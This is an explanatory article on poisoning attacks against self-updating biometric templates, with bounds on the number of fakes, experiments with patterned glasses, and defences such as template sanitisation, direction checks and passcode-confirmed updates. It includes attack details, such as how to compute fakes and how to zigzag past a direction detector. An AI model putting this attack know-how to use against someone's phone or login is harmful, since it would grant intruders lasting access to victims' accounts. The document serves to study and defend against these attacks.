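Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published a theoretical answer in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the question to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. Nelson recalls that he and his colleagues had built an email virus detector without considering that someone might contaminate its training data.

The model treats every point within a fixed distance of the average as normal. It adds each new normal point to the average and never removes any. The attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the data once the attack begins. This model is the same as an infinite-window centroid, so the result also applies to biometric templates.

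Let D be the distance from the victim's centroid to the attacker's face, and d the greatest distance from the centroid at which the system still learns from a sample. The best fake lies at distance d from the current centroid, on the straight line to the attacker's face. By the update formula, it moves the centroid d/n towards that face, which is farther than any other fake the system would learn from.

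With a finite window, n stays the same and so does the length of each step. Replacing the victim's centroid with the attacker's therefore takes about

n · D/d

fakes. With an infinite window the steps shrink, because the first has length d/(n + 1), the second d/(n + 2), and so on. After i fakes the centroid has moved

d · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ d · ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least

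n · (exp(D/d) − 1)

fakes. The effort grows in proportion to the distance with a finite window, and exponentially with an infinite one. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, extended the analysis to finite windows and gave a new proof of the infinite-window bound.

In the example, d is 1. Suppose n is 10 and the attacker's face is at distance 2, where it scores 1/3 and the system rejects it. Replacing the centroid takes 20 fakes with a finite window. With an infinite window, the bound is 64 fakes, and adding up the individual steps gives 68.

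But the attacker doesn't need to replace the template completely. The system accepts any face within 1.5 of the centroid, so the attacker gets in once the centroid has moved by 0.5. This takes five fakes with a finite window and seven with an infinite one.

| Distance the centroid has to move | Finite window, n = 10 | Infinite window, 10 samples so far | Infinite window, 100 samples so far |
|---|---|---|---|
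| 0.5d | 5 | 7 | 66 |
| 1d | 10 | 19 | 173 |
| 2d | 20 | 68 | 643 |

For a newly enrolled user, the infinite window offers little protection against the first successful break-in. As samples accumulate, it becomes much harder to poison and, for the same reason, slower to follow the user's own changes. In this example, once the centroid has moved by 1d, the attacker's own face is close enough to meet the update threshold, so the attacker can continue without fakes.

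Biggio and colleagues' 2012 paper prints these bounds with the update threshold θ in place of the distance d, apparently by mistake. In their derivation, each fake is at distance 1/θ − 1, and Kloft and Laskov measure the centroid's movement in units of the detector's radius, which is also a distance. The printed formula would also make a stricter threshold easier to attack. In the example, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces d from 1 to 0.25, so the number of fakes needed for a finite window rises from 20 to 80. Under the printed formula, it would fall from 40 to 25.

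How often the system updates matters too. If an infinite-window system collects samples and revises its template only T times during the attack, Nelson's bound becomes

n · (1 − D/(d · T))^(−T) − n

With the same numbers, the minimum number of fakes the attacker needs rises from 64 to 84 with ten revisions, and to 119 with five. All the fakes in a batch have to lie within reach of the same centroid, so the attacker cannot use each small movement immediately. With only two revisions, the attack would fail however many fakes were used, because each revision moves the centroid by less than d.

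### Other ways of forgetting old samples

The finite window in these calculations removes one average sample's worth of data at each update. A system could instead store the individual samples and choose which one to discard. Kloft and Laskov compare several rules for making that choice in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a longer account of their work.

Discarding a random sample gives the same result on average. If the system discards the oldest sample instead, the attacker's effort is still proportional to the distance, but the attack can be faster. In the example, if all ten original pictures lie at the old centroid, the attacker needs 13 fakes instead of 20. This is because each of the first ten fakes removes a whole genuine picture, whereas average removal also takes away part of what the attacker added earlier.

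Kloft and Laskov had more hope for a rule that discards the stored sample nearest to the new one, since it preserves more of the variety in the data. They simulated 500 attack samples against a window of 100. The centroid still moved at a steady rate, which increased with the number of dimensions. The rule withstood the attack about as well as an infinite window when the data had only a few dimensions, but it was no safer than average removal when the data had 100. Face embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so this rule is unlikely to protect them much.

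### When genuine samples arrive in between

The bounds so far assume that the attacker supplies every sample. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a finite window in which only a share ν of the new samples comes from the attacker. The rest come from normal use and are centred on the original template.

Suppose the centroid has already moved a distance m. An attack sample moves it forward by d/n, and a genuine sample pulls it back by m/n on average. The two effects balance when ν · d = (1 − ν) · m, so the average displacement can never exceed

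m = d · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 20% of the samples can move the centroid by 0.25d on average, however long the attack lasts. In the example, the attacker would need to supply a third of the samples to be accepted and two thirds to replace the template. Kloft and Laskov regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because below the critical share even unlimited effort fails.

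They tested the result on requests to a web server, using 2,950 normal requests and 20 kinds of intrusion. Depending on the intrusion, the attacker needed to control between 5% and 15% of the traffic. For one intrusion, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. The required shares were fairly low because the intrusions lay outside the normal region by at most 0.18 of its radius.

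For a face template, the guarantee is weaker in practice. A busy web server receives normal requests all the time, but a user may log in twice a day or be away for a fortnight. While she is away, the attacker can supply every sample, and the earlier bounds apply again. The limit also applies only to the average displacement. With ten samples in the window and a third of the updates coming from the attacker, that average is 0.5d, but the formula allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.36d. A run of fakes could therefore get the attacker in even if fakes made up less than a third of updates over the long term.

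The calculation also assumes that the system continues to learn from every genuine sample after the centroid has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this "rather artificial". In reality, some of the victim's samples would eventually fall outside the update distance and stop pulling the centroid back, which would speed up the attack. Their longer account therefore adds a limit, α, on the share of normal samples that the detector may reject. If the share exceeds α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The average displacement then stays below

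d · [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For ν = 20% and α = 1%, this is 0.26d, barely more than the original 0.25d. But a face system with a strict update threshold may ignore many genuine samples even when nobody is attacking it, so it could not use a limit as low as 1%. With α = 50%, the formula gives 1.5d, which is enough for the attacker in the example to get in.

### Experiments on face templates

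Biggio and colleagues tested the attack in 2012 on 40 people, with 60 pictures of each. The pictures came from two webcam sessions about two weeks apart, with different lighting and facial expressions. The system described faces by principal component analysis and averaged ten pictures of each person to make a template. It used another ten pictures per person to set that person's thresholds. The acceptance threshold let in 1% of impostor attempts in these data, and the update threshold let in none. The remaining 40 pictures per person served as test data.

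The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of the features, the template, the update rule and both thresholds. During the attack, the system received only fake samples. Biggio and colleagues tried every combination of attacker and victim, 1,560 pairs in all.

With a finite window, most attacks replaced the victim's centroid with the attacker's after 10 to 20 fakes. After five fakes, the system already accepted the attacker's own face in 10% to 20% of attempts, averaged over the possible attackers for each victim. After ten, the rate was close to 50% for most victims. Biggio and colleagues concentrated on these early stages because they thought an attacker would often be caught after more than ten attempts.

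The victims' own acceptance rates hardly changed over the first five fakes, so they would have had little reason to suspect anything. After ten fakes, the rates had fallen considerably for most victims, and the system accepted the attacker more often than the victim.

The infinite window required many more fakes for a complete replacement, as the theory predicts, but the attacker's acceptance rate still rose significantly within the first few. Starting with five enrolment pictures instead of ten halved the number of fakes needed under both rules, which also matches the formulas.

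These results come from a nearly ideal attack on a weak matcher. Even without an attack, the system accepted fewer than half of the genuine attempts by several users. With n = 10, replacement took 10 to 20 fakes, which also implies that most attackers' faces were only one to two update distances from the victim's centroid. Biggio and colleagues reported results for one random division of the pictures rather than an average over many, but they observed that other divisions made no substantial difference.

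The update threshold was so strict that most users' templates never changed in the test without an attack. The experiment therefore measured the damage that self-update can allow, but could not measure how much it helps honest users.

A later study, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), relaxes some of the assumptions and reports that the attack can also succeed with different matchers, when the system stores several templates per person, and when the attacker has more realistic knowledge.

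Roli and colleagues illustrate the limited-knowledge case with one attacker and one victim. The system averaged the latest five pictures that had met the update threshold. The attacker did not know the template but had a picture of the victim, such as one from a social network, that was similar enough to meet the threshold and start the sequence of fakes. This attacker needed more fakes than one with perfect knowledge, but in both cases the system accepted the attacker with high probability after about half the fakes needed to replace the template completely. An attacker may therefore be able to start without stealing the template, but one attacker-victim pair cannot show how often a public picture would be similar enough.

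In this example the victim's acceptance rate also fell quickly. Roli and colleagues note that storing several templates per person can reduce this side effect, presumably because the victim can still match the templates the attacker has not changed. This helps the victim keep access, but it may also make the attack harder to notice.

### The price of adaptation

Biggio and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade adaptation against security. In a centroid system, both depend on the weight of a new sample, 1/n. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large finite window as a compromise. With n = 100 instead of 10, the attacker in the example needs 50 fakes instead of five to get in. But after the woman starts wearing glasses, ten updates would close only about 10% of the gap, compared with 65% when n = 10.

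A stricter update threshold shortens each step of the attack, but it also prevents the system from learning larger honest changes. It may hinder honest users more than a well-informed attacker. Honest users' pictures vary with lighting and expression and often miss the threshold, whereas the attacker can calculate a fake that just meets it. In the 2012 experiment, the strict threshold stopped nearly all honest updates but did not stop the attack.

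The severity of the trade-off depends on the matcher. The bounds limit an attacker on any system that uses these averaging rules and straight-line distances, but the ratio D/d has to be measured for each system. If a better matcher placed an attacker's face five update distances from the victim's centroid, a complete replacement would take 50 fakes with a finite window of ten and at least 1,475 with an infinite one.

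The bounds also assume that the attacker can produce a picture for every point on the line between the two faces, which is easier with principal components than with a neural network. The formulas do not directly apply to systems that compare angles instead of distances, or that retrain a separate classifier for each user. The 2013 results suggest that the vulnerability is not limited to one matcher, but they do not show how many fakes another system would withstand.

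## Poisoned face templates and the defences against them

An obvious objection to the poisoning attacks that Biggio and colleagues simulated is that the attacker doesn't need them. The system learns from a fake only after accepting it as the victim, so the first fake already gives the attacker access. Someone who can unlock a phone with a photograph of its owner can do so again without altering the template.

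Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) raise this objection themselves in *Biometric Backdoors*. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker could show the system the exact picture computed for the attack. They argue that if such a picture could pass the test for a living person, so could a print of the victim's face, and poisoning would be unnecessary.

Poisoning still makes sense for an attacker who wants repeated access, because they no longer need a fake face once the template is poisoned. They would keep that access even if presentation attack detection improved. This would help a colleague who wants to read every message for a year, but not a thief who wants to read only one.

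Photographs also fail against a system that detects flat pictures. The attacker then has to present their own live face to the camera and can change it only by wearing something. Lovisotto and colleagues study this attacker, who has one picture of the victim but does not know the template. Part of the objection remains, because the first disguise that the system learns from also unlocks the phone and the attacker could wear it every time, but poisoning makes the disguise unnecessary.

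### An attack with patterned glasses

The attacker wears glasses with calculated colour patterns on the frame, like those of Sharif and colleagues. In its simplest form, the calculation looks for the pattern δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(y)‖

Here x is a picture of the attacker, x + δ is the same picture with the glasses on, y is the known picture of the victim, and f is the network that turns pictures into embeddings. The attacker never looks exactly the same twice, so Lovisotto and colleagues fitted each pattern to as many as 50 pictures of the attacker at once. They also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

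The calculation first finds a pattern that leaves the attacker's embedding where it was, so that the network still recognises the attacker's own face. It then changes the pattern gradually until the embedding approaches the victim's, and saves all the intermediate patterns. These form a series of appearances that leads from the attacker's face towards the victim's.

The attacker uses this series roughly in reverse. At first the system accepts only appearances near the victim's end of the series. Once it has learned from one of these, it also accepts faces slightly closer to the attacker's, so each new pair of glasses can alter the face less, until the attacker needs none.

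The attacker must choose where in the series to start without knowing the system's acceptance threshold. Systems may also limit wrong guesses. Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failed attempts. Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker therefore practises on other people whose pictures are available, and records how much alteration it takes before the system accepts a sample and how far that sample then lies from the known picture. They expected these values to be similar across victims, because face networks are trained to keep everyone about equally far apart. Practice on ten attacker–victim pairs was enough. Depending on the network, the system accepted 79% to 83% of the samples chosen this way. After a rejection, the attacker moves to a pattern closer to the victim and tries again.

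This practice requires a copy of the system on which failures have no consequences. A copy is easy to get if the attacker can buy the same device or download the same software, and much harder to get if the matcher runs only on a company's server.

### How often the attack succeeded

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on three face recognition networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, with three matching rules. One rule uses a centroid, another compares a new sample with the nearest stored sample, and the third is a one-class SVM. Each rule had two versions, one that weighted all stored samples equally and one that favoured recent samples.

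Every victim enrolled with ten pictures. The system added each accepted sample to the template and never discarded any. It used the same threshold for accepting a sample and updating the template, as the researchers say current products generally do. They tested 1,000 random attacker–victim pairs and counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the range across the three networks, with failed attempts included in the count.

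| Matching rule | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, equal weights | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Centroid, recent samples favoured | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample, equal weights | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample, recent samples favoured | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| One-class SVM, equal weights | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| One-class SVM, recent samples favoured | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

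The nearest-sample rule is weak because it does no averaging. Suppose the system accepts anything within distance 1 of the template, and the attacker's face is 1.5 from all the victim's pictures. With the nearest-sample rule, one fake halfway between the two faces is enough, since it is 0.75 from each. With a centroid of ten pictures and an infinite window, the attacker has to move the average by 0.5, which takes seven fakes.

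The same arithmetic suggests that the centroid results depend heavily on the threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues set theirs at the EER, which lay between 0.9% and 3.0%. A phone or a bank would use a stricter threshold that accepts far fewer strangers. If this halved the acceptance distance in the example, the attacker's face would lie three acceptance distances away instead of 1.5, and the attack on the centroid would take 68 fakes instead of seven. A stricter threshold would protect the nearest-sample rule much less, because two well-placed fakes could still get the attacker accepted.

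The glasses were also only simulated by software, which drew them onto existing photographs, covering about 9% of the picture on average. The systems had no presentation attack detection. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning requires finer control over the embedding than ordinary impersonation does, because the exact distances between samples matter. Real glasses under changing light would probably give the attacker less control than the simulation.

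When the attacker computed the glasses on a different network from the target's, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. This attacker still had some knowledge of the target, because the practice runs used the target system. In about 85% of pairs, the attack failed because the system accepted none of the computed appearances. In only 2%, the system accepted some fakes but too few to let the attacker in. The first break-in was harder than the poisoning that followed, so anything that makes evasion harder also protects the template.

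### Why the victim would notice nothing

Lovisotto and colleagues wanted an attack that would not disrupt the victim's own logins, because a victim whom the phone keeps rejecting may enrol again and erase the poisoned template. In their simulations, the attack hardly increased false rejections of victims. It also hardly increased false acceptances of strangers other than the attacker, except for a small rise with the SVM.

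In the 2013 study, by contrast, the victim's rejection rate passed 40% after five fakes and 90% after ten, according to Lovisotto and colleagues. They attribute the difference mainly to how much genuine data the template retained. The 2013 system averaged only the latest five pictures, so five fakes replaced every genuine one. Their own system started with ten genuine pictures and kept them all, so half the template still came from the victim after ten fakes.

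Biggio and colleagues' attacker tried to replace the victim's template, while this one stops as soon as the system accepts both faces. An infinite window slows the attack down but also hides it, because the victim can still get in. The bounds on the number of fakes do not account for this drawback.

### Monitoring false rejections

A designer who cannot keep every fake away from the sensor can monitor the template for changes that look like an attack. Honest users' faces also change, so each defence of this kind depends on an assumption about how they change.

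One option is to limit the false alarm rate. If a detector exceeds the limit, it stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. Kloft and Laskov, who proposed this, measured the rate on 500 normal requests kept out of the training data. A limit of 0.5% seemed practical to them because it would not alert the administrator to every small disturbance. For a working system, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably, and only then learning from it.

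Someone who unlocks a phone ten times a day would need 50 days to produce 500 samples. The phone also cannot reliably identify who produced them. A rejected face may belong to the owner or an impostor, and the phone cannot distinguish the two unless the person then types the passcode. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a biometric system has no separate set of genuine samples to test on, and that their attack caused hardly any rise in false rejections to detect.

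The assumption about honest change is also a problem. The method treats a rise in false rejections as a sign of poisoning, but false rejections also rise when a man grows a beard. The system would then stop updating his template just when he needed it to adapt.

### Restoring a template that drifts too fast

Template sanitisation, which Biggio and colleagues proposed in their 2015 review, looks at the template itself. In the version that Russu describes, the system remembers its recent centroids and compares the current one, cᵢ, with the one from k updates earlier. It keeps the current centroid if

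‖cᵢ − cᵢ₋ₖ‖ ≤ dₛ

and otherwise restores the earlier one. It can also alert an administrator. The idea is that honest samples scatter around the user's usual appearance and largely cancel out, while an attacker's samples all push the centroid the same way.

The limit dₛ has to be small enough to detect an attack that moves the centroid as fast as possible. With a finite window of n samples and an update distance d, k fakes move the centroid by at most k · d/n, so the attack never triggers the defence if dₛ is larger than that. Russu illustrates the method with one attacker and one victim. After a few genuine and impostor attempts, the attacker began submitting fakes. The system detected the attack after four of them and went back to a clean centroid.

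Russu concedes that an attacker can avoid detection by using fakes closer to the current centroid, but expects this to take significantly more of them. How many more depends on the limit. In the earlier example, with a finite window of ten and an update distance of 1, five fakes move the centroid by the necessary 0.5. If the system compares centroids five updates apart and sets the limit dₛ to 0.4, it will catch the attacker at the fifth fake. But fakes at distance 0.8 move the centroid by only 0.08 each, or 0.4 in five updates, which stays within the limit. The attacker then gets in after seven fakes instead of five.

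Sanitisation in effect limits how fast a template can change, for attackers and honest users alike. A limit of 0.1 would force the attacker to use 25 fakes, but it would also stop templates from adapting to honest users. If new glasses shift all of a woman's pictures by 0.8, her first two updates move the centroid by 0.15, and the system undoes them. This will happen every time she tries, because her pictures no longer scatter around the old average.

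Lovisotto and colleagues make the same criticism with an example from their data, in which one man's pictures with a moustache form a separate cluster from his other pictures. They point out that sanitisation and the monitoring of false rejections had both been proposed without a measurement of how many honest updates each would block.

### Checking whether successive updates point the same way

Their own defence ignores how far the template moves and looks at the direction of each update. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the user's centroid and the i-th new sample. For each pair of successive updates, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

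cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

The cosine is 1 if both samples lie in the same direction from the centroid, 0 if the directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For example, with the centroid at (0, 0), fake samples at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give a cosine of 0.99, while genuine samples at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.4) give 0.11. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two samples as poisoning and removes them.

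This defence assumes that honest changes do not keep pointing in one direction. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this assumption on the cases most likely to break it. They sorted the victims' pictures into sequences that shared a characteristic, such as facial hair, glasses, a head turned to the side, or an age within the same three years. This gave more than 1.1 million honest updates to compare with the poisoning sequences. The table shows the detector's EER, which is its error rate when the share of poisoning pairs it misses equals the share of honest pairs it wrongly flags.

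| Honest change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses, especially sunglasses, shift a face's embedding very consistently. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training data contained fewer examples of sunglasses than of different poses and ages, so the networks did not learn to ignore sunglasses.

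With the threshold set at the EER for all the changes combined, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second poisoning sample. At that point the system accepted the attacker's own face in fewer than 6% of attempts. The detection rate is higher than expected from an error rate of 5% to 8% per pair, possibly because the first two fakes resemble each other more than later ones do.

False alarms matter because poisoning is rare, so nearly every pair that the detector flags will be legitimate. At an error rate of 7.7%, a phone that learns from ten samples a week would flag its owner about once every nine days. That does little harm if the phone just discards the two samples, but it would be intolerable if the phone locked itself. The real rate could also be higher, because Lovisotto and colleagues put the legitimate pictures in random order, whereas successive pictures on a phone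 often come from the same room in the same light.

The detector also needs two fakes to compare. The reported results are for the centroid rule, where the first fake rarely lets the attacker in, and the other rules reportedly performed similarly. But with the nearest-sample rule, a single fake let the attacker in for 38% to 61% of pairs. An attacker who stopped there would leave the detector no second fake to compare.

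### An attacker who knows about the direction check

Lovisotto and colleagues tested their detector only on attackers who did not know it existed. In theory, two simple changes to the attack might help an attacker who does know about the detector evade it.

The attacker could zigzag, pointing the fakes alternately to the left and right of the straight line to the attacker's face, each at an angle φ. Successive fakes are then 2φ apart, so the detector measures cos 2φ, while each fake still makes cos φ times the progress of a direct one. When φ is 45 degrees, the detector measures 0, as it would for two unrelated samples, and the attack keeps 71% of its speed. In the example with a finite window, the attacker would then need eight fakes instead of five.

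A designer could respond by comparing each update with several earlier ones, since every second fake in a zigzag points the same way. The attacker could then spread the fakes over more directions, but this would slow the attack further. Both tactics require precise control over the embedding, which patterned glasses may not provide.

An attacker can instead wait for the victim to log in between fakes, which requires no such control. The detector compares only neighbouring updates, so it then never compares two fakes with each other. The victim's samples slow the attack, particularly with a finite window, but the delay may be modest with an infinite window and only one genuine update between fakes. Comparing updates further apart would help here too, but each additional comparison could also flag an honest user.

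A published test of either idea is hard to find. The closest is a dissertation on typing rhythm by Wang (2020), who developed "Frog-Boiling" attacks that change the samples slowly and add random variation to them. Wang also presented a detector that looks for correlation between successive training samples, which resembles the direction check. But Wang added the random variation to get the samples past the classifier, not to adapt the attack to the detector. How well direction checks withstand an informed attacker therefore remains an open question, despite the figure of 99%.

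### Updates that require a passcode

A system can ask users to prove their identity before it updates a face template, instead of judging whether the change looks legitimate. Lovisotto and colleagues call this supervised updating and cite Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, which asks for a PIN or password before an update. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* advises people to enrol again if they sometimes wear certain glasses or if their face has changed greatly. Its *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* tells users whom the camera does not recognise to sign in with a PIN or password and then improve the recognition.

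This rule assumes nothing about how a genuine user's face changes, so it doesn't penalise someone who grows a beard quickly. An attacker with perfect glasses but no PIN cannot change the template. The rule is less convenient, however, because users who don't enrol again keep an outdated template. The protection also depends on the PIN staying secret. Someone who has watched the owner type it might be able to add their own face, and would then keep their access even after the owner changed the PIN.

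Face ID combines both kinds of update. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the phone may keep the data from a successful match if the quality is good enough. If a face narrowly fails to match and the person immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the new data. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) lists the same two routes. The phone requires the passcode for larger changes, where a mistake would be most dangerous, but makes small changes without confirmation.

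Gradual poisoning would have to use the unconfirmed route, where the phone discards added data after a finite number of matches. Lovisotto and colleagues set no such limit in their simulations, partly because they considered an infinite window similar to Face ID. On a real iPhone, a poisoned sample would expire, and the attacker would have to keep replacing it. Apple does not specify whether the phone decides what to learn by comparing new faces only with the enrolment data or also with later additions. If it used only the enrolment data, learning one fake would not make the phone more likely to accept the next, and a gradual attack could not get beyond its first step.

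Face ID also uses infrared and depth images, in which a pattern coloured for an ordinary camera may look quite different. The success rates from the simulations therefore do not estimate the risk to iPhone owners.

Other products update without confirmation too. Apple says Touch ID keeps adding to its map of a fingerprint as the owner uses the sensor. Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* says the phone updates its face model with images from everyday use. It tells owners to enter a PIN, pattern or password before they set up or delete a model, but doesn't mention this step for the updates.

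### Typing, movement and other behaviour

Automatic updating is easier to justify for behavioural profiles than for face templates. In continuous authentication, as *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes it, the system records how a person uses it during a training phase and builds a profile. It then compares the person's behaviour with the profile throughout the session, and if the similarity falls below a threshold, it asks for further proof or ends the session. The profile has to be stable, but people's behaviour changes over time. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems* (2025), a survey, warns that changes in how people type and move the mouse can make such systems less accurate.

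In *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in 133 people who had typed the same password repeatedly over 110 days. Two thirds showed statistically significant changes in timing. Their system checks how a person types the password at login, then monitors the person's ordinary typing. It follows gradual changes in password typing by adjusting a small part of a neural network and leaving the rest fixed.

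They name slow poisoning as one of the main threats to adaptive systems and include a "trust anchor" against it. The system tries out several versions of the adjustable part, called adapters, and gives each adapter A the score

F(A) = separation − λ · D(A, A₀)

The separation is how much further impostors' samples lie from the user's samples than the user's samples lie from one another. D is the distance between the adapter and a fixed reference A₀, and λ is the weight given to that distance. Sanitisation limits how fast a template can move, whereas the anchor penalises moving far, however slowly. In principle the anchor protects better against a patient attacker, but it also makes it harder for the template to follow an honest user whose typing has changed a great deal over the years.

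Dibya and colleagues did not test whether the anchor works. They acknowledge that all their impostors were zero-effort, meaning that none tried to imitate a particular user. The system's EER was 3.77% for the password and 10.05% for ordinary typing. They multiply the two rates to get a 0.38% chance of a successful attack, which assumes that the errors are independent and that the impostor makes no effort. The scoring formula is also a problem because it needs samples already labelled as the user's or an impostor's. A system that learns during use has no such labels, and poisoning exploits their absence.

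Other recent work on behavioural biometrics also does not test poisoning. Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026), in *LABBA*, identify people by how they blow on their phone, using a small language model to assess the evidence and produce the decision. They list stolen or altered templates, imitation and replayed recordings among the threats and argue that their system resists them, but their experiments only compared the recordings of 50 participants with one another. The system compares each attempt with recordings from enrolment, and they describe no automatic updates that an attacker could exploit. Verma, Moghaddam and Anwar (2021), in *Data-driven behavioural biometrics for continuous and adaptive user verification*, attacked their own system, which recognises people by the movements of their phone and watch, but they altered the samples submitted for verification, which tests evasion rather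 than poisoning.

This lack of tests is unfortunate, because some defences that are poorly suited to phones could work well for continuous authentication. A person who types all day produces far more samples than one who unlocks a phone ten times, so the system could set some aside to measure its false rejections reliably. An intruder who gets ten minutes at an unlocked computer would also supply only a small share of that day's data, and Kloft and Laskov's analysis suggests that below a critical share even a persistent attacker fails. However, a system that learns from everything it accepts during a session gives the intruder many chances to influence it in those ten minutes.
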